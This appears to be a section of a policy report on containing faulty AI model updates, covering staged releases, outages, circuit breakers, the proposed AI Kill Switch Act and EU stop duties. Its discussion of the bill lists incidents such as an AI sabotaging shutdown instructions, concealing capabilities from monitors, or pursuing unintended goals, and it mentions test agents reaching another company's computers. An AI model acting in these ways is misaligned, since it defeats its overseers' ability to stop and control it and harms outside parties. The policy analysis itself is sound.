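In a *staged release*, the firm moves a few functions to the new version and waits before moving the rest. If the invented firm starts with four functions, an update that raises the error rate to 3% causes 40 extra errors a day instead of 400.

The trial has to run long enough to detect the rise. Suppose the firm wants to catch a rise from $p_0 = 2\%$ to $p_1 = 3\%$ with 95% probability and to reject a healthy update only 1% of the time. The number of decisions that people must check is

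$$n = \left(\frac{2.33\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+1.64\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2 \approx 3{,}700$$

where 2.33 and 1.64 are the values of the standard normal distribution for 1% and 5%. With the usual 200 audits per function, the four functions provide 800 a day, so the trial takes five days and allows 200 extra errors.

For a small fault, starting with four functions reduces errors only if the firm checks a larger share of their decisions. If all 40 functions moved at once, the firm would collect 3,700 audits in about half a day and make nearly 200 extra errors in that time. Starting with four functions produces about as many errors, because detecting the fault takes the same number of audits and people still audit one decision in five. If clerks instead approve every decision in the four functions, as in the staged restart, the trial takes one day and produces 40 extra errors, most of which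 the clerks stop.

Staging saves much more when the fault is large and obvious. If a new version gets every payment wrong and somebody stops it after an hour, it will have taken about 400 irreversible actions if 40 functions were using it, but about 40 if only four were. The delay comes from reacting to the fault rather than collecting evidence of it, so the damage grows with the number of functions on the new version.

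The trial may still miss a small decline. Detecting a rise in the error rate to 2.25% takes about 52,000 checked decisions, or 13 days of checking every decision in the four functions. Few firms would wait that long, so the breaker has to keep adding up evidence after the full release.

The four functions may also include none that the update damaged. If they are chosen at random, this happens 30% of the time when the update damages ten of the 40 functions, and 72% of the time when it damages three. The firm can improve its chances of catching the damage by choosing functions that differ in output format, language and use of images. Or it can send 10% of every function's requests to the new version, which covers all 40 functions with the same 4,000 decisions a day. Each function's software must then be able to read the output of both versions.

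A firm can't stage a change that it doesn't know about. Only the provider can release new serving software to a few customers first.

### CrowdStrike's 78 minutes

Even a fast reversal of a faulty update can achieve little. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to Windows computers running its Falcon software. According to CrowdStrike's review, the file went out at 04:09 UTC and the company reverted it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Microsoft estimated that the file affected 8.5 million computers.

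The reversal protected computers that hadn't yet received the file. Many of the others crashed each time they started, so they couldn't download the correction. Repairs took days because somebody usually had to start each computer in recovery mode and delete the file by hand, which often required a recovery key if the disk was encrypted.

CrowdStrike released new versions of its software in stages, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. Neither protection covered this type of configuration file, which went to everyone at once. The fault appeared as soon as a computer loaded the file, so releasing it to 1% of computers first would probably have revealed the fault with about a hundredth of the damage. CrowdStrike began staging these files too after the incident. Pinning an AI model's version leaves a similar gap, because the software that serves the model can still change.

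The damage from a bad model update can take as long to repair as the damage from CrowdStrike's file, even though that file had nothing to do with a language model and a bad model update won't stop a computer from starting. If the hypothetical firm rolls the model back in ten minutes and then corrects 400 wrong decisions at 15 minutes each, the corrections take 100 hours of work.

### Different models for different functions

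The firm could also run 20 functions on one company's model and 20 on another's, so that a bad update to either reaches only half the fleet. In Theorem 2.11, this lowers $g$ from 1 to 0.5 and the floor from €1,008 to €509. These figures assume that the other 20 functions have no shared fault, but they do have one because the second model gets updates too.

Suppose each of the two models has a 1% chance of a bad update per period, independently of the other. Compared with using one model, the firm gets bad updates about twice as often, but each one hits half as many functions. The average harm over the worst 5% of periods is still €1,008 per function. Over the worst 1% of periods, it falls from €5,000 to about €2,530. Using two models therefore makes it less likely that every function is hit at once, but it doesn't lower the average damage from updates.

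If the second model is weaker, that protection adds errors every day. With an error rate of 2.5% instead of 2%, the 20 functions that use it make 100 extra errors a day, or 25,000 in a year of 250 working days. By comparison, a bad update that raises the error rate to 3% in all 40 functions causes 400 extra errors if the breaker stops it after one day. The firm also has to test updates to both models, and each model's breaker has only half as many audits.

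A second model is therefore hard to justify as a way to reduce ordinary errors. It makes more sense where two functions must not fail together. For example, a function that approves refunds and one that checks them for fraud should probably run on different models. Even then they will share some errors, since models from different companies often give the same wrong answer.

They may also share infrastructure. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that each company gave a different explanation for the overlapping chatbot outages of September 3, 2026. OpenAI blamed a routing error, Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem, and SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, confirmed an outage at its Memphis computing centre and apologised to its affected "compute partners". Other companies evidently use that centre, but nobody has publicly confirmed that the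 outages at OpenAI or Anthropic began there. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* leaves open whether the outages were a coincidence or came from a shared dependency that outsiders can't see.

A firm that relied on two of these providers would have had trouble whatever the cause of the outages. OpenAI's routing error lasted about 34 minutes. According to eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, it began after the problems at the other two, and Grok's outage lasted 3 hours and 37 minutes. If two providers were each down 0.5% of the time (an invented figure) and failed independently, they would be down together for about 13 minutes a year. OpenAI and Anthropic had errors at the same time for about half an hour that morning. One morning is weak evidence, but firms should be wary of estimating the risk of a joint outage by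 multiplying the two providers' outage probabilities.

The coding tool Cursor can use models from several providers but still had problems, which it attributed to the faults at Grok and Claude. International Business Times Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports As ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini Crashed* also says that Google never confirmed a full outage of Gemini. Google did report problems with newly created access keys that day. Customers who already had a key may have been able to switch to Gemini, but those who rushed to create one that day might not have been.

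### Fixed rules in place of a model

Ordinary program code gives the same answer to the same input every time, and a model update doesn't change it. In the asset-management design in *The Self Driving Portfolio*, the agents run on language models, but code does all the numerical work, including the statistics and the optimisers that calculate how much to invest in each type of asset. The paper recommends relying on these optimisers for stability when the provider changes the model.

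An update can still affect the steps where a model makes a judgement. For example, a model chooses the expected return for each type of asset from the results of several formulas, and its choice must lie between the lowest and highest results. For US growth stocks, the results ranged from 3.2% to 13.3% a year, and the model chose 6.2%. An update that made the model more optimistic could raise that figure to 10% without crossing any limit, and the optimisers would then correctly calculate a portfolio from a bad forecast.

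Another agent, acting as chief risk officer, enforces the strictest limits, such as a cap on how far the portfolio may stray from its benchmark. Comparing a number with a cap doesn't require judgement, so it would be safer to let code make the final check. The paper also doesn't test how the system behaves when its model changes. It gives one illustrative run. All three authors co-founded Altbridge, a company that works on AI for investment firms.

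The invented firm could split refunds between the model and ordinary code in the same way. The model would read the customer's message and pick a reason from a fixed list, and the code would look up the order, apply the refund policy and calculate the amount. An update could still make the model pick the wrong reason, but it couldn't turn a €40 refund into a €4,000 one.

Some functions may not need a model. If fixed rules can run ten of the 40 functions, $g$ falls to 0.75 and the floor in the example falls to about €759. Unlike a second model, rules don't add another provider's updates. They can still fail, as Knight Capital's ordinary trading software did, and they handle unusual cases badly. The best candidates for fixed rules are functions with structured inputs and irreversible actions, such as paying an invoice that exactly matches its purchase order.

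## Who can stop a model that many organisations use

When a provider releases a bad update, the invented firm may be one of thousands of customers that start getting worse answers. Its breaker and kill switch cover only its own 40 functions. The other customers keep using the model until they notice the fault themselves, and only the provider can fix it for all of them.

### What each party sees

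The firm has the best evidence, because its auditors can check whether a customer was entitled to a refund. But that evidence covers only its own work, so the firm may spend days looking for a local cause while other firms do the same.

The provider handles requests from every organisation that uses the model, so it can see when refusals double or answers get shorter. But it rarely learns whether an organisation's decision, such as giving a refund, was right. A public authority normally sees neither the requests nor the decisions, so it has to rely on reports from companies and the press.

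| Party | What it can detect | What it can switch off |
|---|---|---|
| Firm that uses the model | Wrong decisions in its own functions | Its own functions |
| Cloud company that resells the model | Outages and unusual traffic on its own service | The model for customers of that service |
| Provider | Outages, changes in the length, format or refusal rate of answers, complaints from many customers | A model version, a feature or an account |
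| Public authority | Whatever others report | Nothing directly, but it may be able to order a company to act |

If the provider has published a model's weights, customers can run copies on their own machines. Nobody can stop all of those copies, and the provider can't silently change them.

Because nobody combines the firms' evidence, small faults can go unnoticed for a long time. If an update raises the error rate from 2% to 2.1%, the invented firm makes 40 extra errors a day, but the error count in its pooled audit of 8,000 decisions rises by only 0.6 standard deviations. If 100 such firms combined their audits, the rise would be 6.4 standard deviations, and they could detect the fault on the first day.

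Small firms would gain even more. Forty firms with one function each could together detect a rise to 3% as quickly as the invented firm does.

### A circuit breaker across organisations

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government in August 2026, proposes monitoring agents across many organisations, with tiered circuit breakers. It addresses a different problem, in which agents that work correctly destabilise a market by acting in unison. For example, if an energy company lowers its price slightly, thousands of shopping agents might switch to it at once. The company then raises its price because of the sudden demand, and the agents all move to the next seller, which does the same.

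The monitor would track how much switching there is across marketplaces and how closely the agents' actions are correlated. If these measures showed trouble, the breaker would pause the agents or limit how fast they can act. A compulsory delay between an agent's decision and the transaction would give people and other agents more time to respond. At the lowest tier, each agent would have hard limits on its actions, resource use and tool calls. The paper compares this arrangement with circuit breakers in financial markets and concedes that the thresholds are hard to set.

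A circuit breaker for model updates would need a different signal, such as the audited error rate of each model version. Each firm could report daily which model version it uses, how many decisions it audited, how many errors it found and its normal error rate. None of this reveals anything about a customer. Without the model version, nobody could connect the errors to an update. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that a firm usually can't observe which models other organisations use unless a shared agreement requires them to disclose it.

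The paper also recommends that such agreements make incident reporting compulsory. Participants would sign their records cryptographically, which commits them to the records' accuracy, and a shared identity system would link each agent to a responsible organisation. A similar approach worked in a small 2025 trial by Swift, the bank-messaging network, in which 13 banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data. Banks have an unusually strong reason to cooperate on fraud, though, because the same criminals move from one bank to another.

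Most firms have less reason to report their own AI errors. The general incident databases mainly record harm that is already public, and according to the paper, this is likely to continue because firms worry about their reputations. Firms might be somewhat more willing to report errors to an independent body that published only the totals for each model version.

Somebody must also have the power to act on the warning. In a marketplace with agreed rules, the operator could pause the agents. Where agents from different organisations interact without shared rules, no single operator can halt a failure that spreads between platforms. It is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it stopped other organisations' work.

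A bad model update is easier to stop, because the provider can already roll the model back for all its customers. But it lacks evidence that their decisions have become worse, so for ordinary updates, sharing error counts would probably help more than creating a new power to shut models down.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The US government ordered the shutdown of Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable 5 on national security grounds in June 2026, according to TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026). There was no law written for the purpose, so the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law", as a July 2026 press release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, puts it.

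Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, want to create an explicit power. On July 23, 2026 they introduced H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives. In the text that Lieu's office published, dated July 13, a company is covered if it meets all of these conditions:

- It operates an AI system whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices, or a product that incorporates such a system.
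- It offers the system to others, for example through an API or a hosted service.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would revisit these definitions within 90 days and then every year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would be exempt. The invented firm wouldn't be covered, because it uses the model for its own work, but a large reseller or software company might be.

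DHS would have to write rules that require covered companies to be able to:

- stop inference
- end users' access
- suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that poses certain risks
- shut the system down completely

The rules would also require companies to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of becoming aware of it.

The bill also lists gentler measures. A company could slow the model down, disable one of its capabilities, or move an operation that depends on the model to a backup system or an earlier version. Returning to an earlier version is the rollback that firms need after a bad update, but DHS only has to *consider* requiring it. The press release says the act would "establish a graduated response framework", which is stronger than the bill's wording.

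After a covered incident, DHS could order the company to take action proportionate to how serious and immediate the incident is. DHS would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order itself, since the bill gives DHS no direct access to its servers. The company would also have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where practicable, and confirm to DHS that it had complied. DHS would then verify compliance, for instance through an audit or inspection.

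A company has 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, but the order stays in force while DHS decides. DHS has five days to answer, and no answer counts as a refusal. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of its issue. The company's customers cannot appeal. Violations carry penalties of up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day if they concern an emergency order.

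The bill hasn't passed. As of November 26, it was in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted it passed before this Congress ends on January 3, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Otherwise, someone will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, where Lieu will be in the Democratic leadership. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's outlook, lists mandatory kill switches among the ideas with growing support in both parties. But AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) notes that President Trump has resisted anything that could hinder the industry, so the bill's prospects are uncertain even with Democrats in control of Congress.

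### Would a bad update count as an incident?

The bill defines a covered incident as any of four things that happen outside red-teaming (simulated attacks to find weaknesses) or other structured testing:

1. sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one
2. unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage
3. the system's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
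4. a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend

An update that makes a model worse at matching invoices involves no sabotage or concealment, so it would usually have to meet the damage test. In the invented firm, a rise in errors from 2% to 3% costs €20,000 a day. If euros and dollars are treated as equal, one firm would take almost 14 years to lose $100 million, but 1,000 such firms would lose it in five days. Small errors in a widely used model could therefore be enough to cross the threshold.

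It isn't clear that thousands of separate losses would count as one "occurrence", the bill's term. DHS also might not find out about them, because neither it nor the provider sees individual firms' losses.

The fourth category might cover some bad updates. Its examples include a system that acts against its instructions in critical infrastructure "or another high-stakes context", a phrase the bill doesn't define. If a hospital's triage agent began to ignore an instruction to refer certain patients to a doctor, a lawyer could argue that it qualifies. It would be harder to argue that a model that writes amounts in cents is pursuing an unintended goal.

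Even when an update qualifies, the order may come too late. OpenAI rolled back the flattering version of GPT-4o within about five days, well before a 15-day report would have been due. Providers usually want to fix ordinary faults anyway, so the power to compel them matters more when they disagree that a model is dangerous.

The bill might not cover the incident that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast points out that the attack on Hugging Face began during an internal test with a model that OpenAI hadn't released, while the bill excludes structured testing and applies to systems offered to others. Arguably, the test stopped being a test once the agents reached another company's computers, and the bill's definition of red-teaming supports this by requiring a "controlled environment". But a law written in response to an incident shouldn't need that argument to cover it.

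### A shutdown order can halt every customer

TechRepublic objects that a firm whose functions all use one model would lose them all if DHS ordered the provider to shut it down, and suggests having a second model ready. Gartner's *The U.S. Kill Switch Act Demands Vendor-Agnostic Agentic AI* adds that a firm whose software connects directly to one provider could not redirect the work. Gartner sells advice on this, but the June shutdown showed that the risk exists even without the bill.

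At the invented cost of €5 per delayed decision, a one-day stop would cost 1,000 firms like the one in the example a total of €200 million, twice the damage threshold for a covered incident. The order could last much longer than a day. Even if the provider objected immediately, DHS could take five days to answer, and by then each firm would have lost at least €1 million.

The bill only partly addresses this objection. DHS must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when it writes the rules on shutdown capability. The paragraph on emergency orders doesn't repeat this duty, but requires the action to be proportionate to the incident, which isn't the same as weighing the harm the action would do. The duty would also rarely cover work such as refunds and invoices, which is rarely critical infrastructure. The bill would protect ordinary firms better if it required DHS to consider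 the effect on customers before each order, and to order a return to an earlier version of the model instead of a full shutdown where that would be safe.

In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says the government is very unlikely to be able to use such a law quickly against a cyberattack. He also fears "a sort of false baseline of safety", where companies meet the legal minimum and stop there. This second worry has some basis, because the bill sets no time limit for stopping a model. Unless DHS sets one in its rules, a company that takes three hours to shut down a model might comply just as well as one that takes 35 seconds.

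Supporters reply that no law currently guarantees that companies can shut their models down. That is a good reason to require the capability, but a weaker reason to let the government decide when to use it. Congress could require the capability without giving the government that power.

### Stop duties in finance and in the EU's AI Act

For years, financial regulators have required controls that cover many automated functions at once. The EU's AI Act requires a way to stop each high-risk system, but that requirement doesn't apply yet.

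| Rule | Applies | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 15c3-5 (US) | Since 2011 | All of a broker's orders together, as well as single orders |
| RTS 6 (EU) | Since January 2018 | Any or all of a trading firm's open orders |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (EU) | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Each high-risk system separately |
| AI Kill Switch Act (US) | Not law | A whole model, for all its customers |

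Rule 15c3-5 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission applies to brokers with direct access to a market. They must set credit or capital limits in advance, for each customer and for the broker as a whole, and their systems must reject orders that would exceed those limits. The rule comes closest to an aggregate circuit breaker because it requires an automatic limit for the broker as a whole, though it doesn't prescribe a kill switch.

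Knight Capital's 2012 loss led to the first enforcement case under this rule. According to the SEC's order, the account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the account to any automatic control over the firm's total exposure. A firm has the same weakness if it charts its AI agents' errors but doesn't connect the chart to an automatic control.

RTS 6, the EU's technical standard for algorithmic trading, requires investment firms to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders at every trading venue they are connected to. A firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, so that it can stop one without stopping the others. Under a separate control for single strategies, the system switches itself off after a set number of repeated executions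 and stays off until a designated employee turns it back on.

Trading venues have their own kill function under a related EU standard, so a firm that has lost control of its systems can ask the venue to cancel its orders. Customers of an AI provider could benefit from a similar arrangement, with the provider blocking a customer's account on request if the customer's own gateway fails.

These rules are easier to apply to trading than to office work. Each order has a monetary value, so a firm can add orders up, and they all pass through a few gateways. The invented firm can't as easily add a wrongly sorted complaint to a wrong payment. It could still apply a trading-style limit to the total its functions pay out in an hour.

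The AI Act's stop duties cover only high-risk systems, which include many of those used for hiring and credit scoring. Under Article 14, the company that builds such a system (the provider) must let people interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar that brings it to a safe state. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses the system must monitor it. If the organisation has reason to think the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

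Both duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on July 27 and postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Most of the invented firm's functions, including refunds and invoice matching, would probably never fall under either article.

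Neither article explicitly requires a control across functions. Suppose a firm uses one model to screen job applicants and to score loan applications, and an update makes the screening discriminate against older applicants. Article 26 clearly requires the firm to suspend the screening. Loan scoring is a separate system with its own monitoring, and its record may still look normal. But the firm now knows that the model behind both systems has changed for the worse, which may well be reason enough to suspend loan scoring too. If courts read Article 26 that way, firms would need to know which of their high-risk systems share a model.
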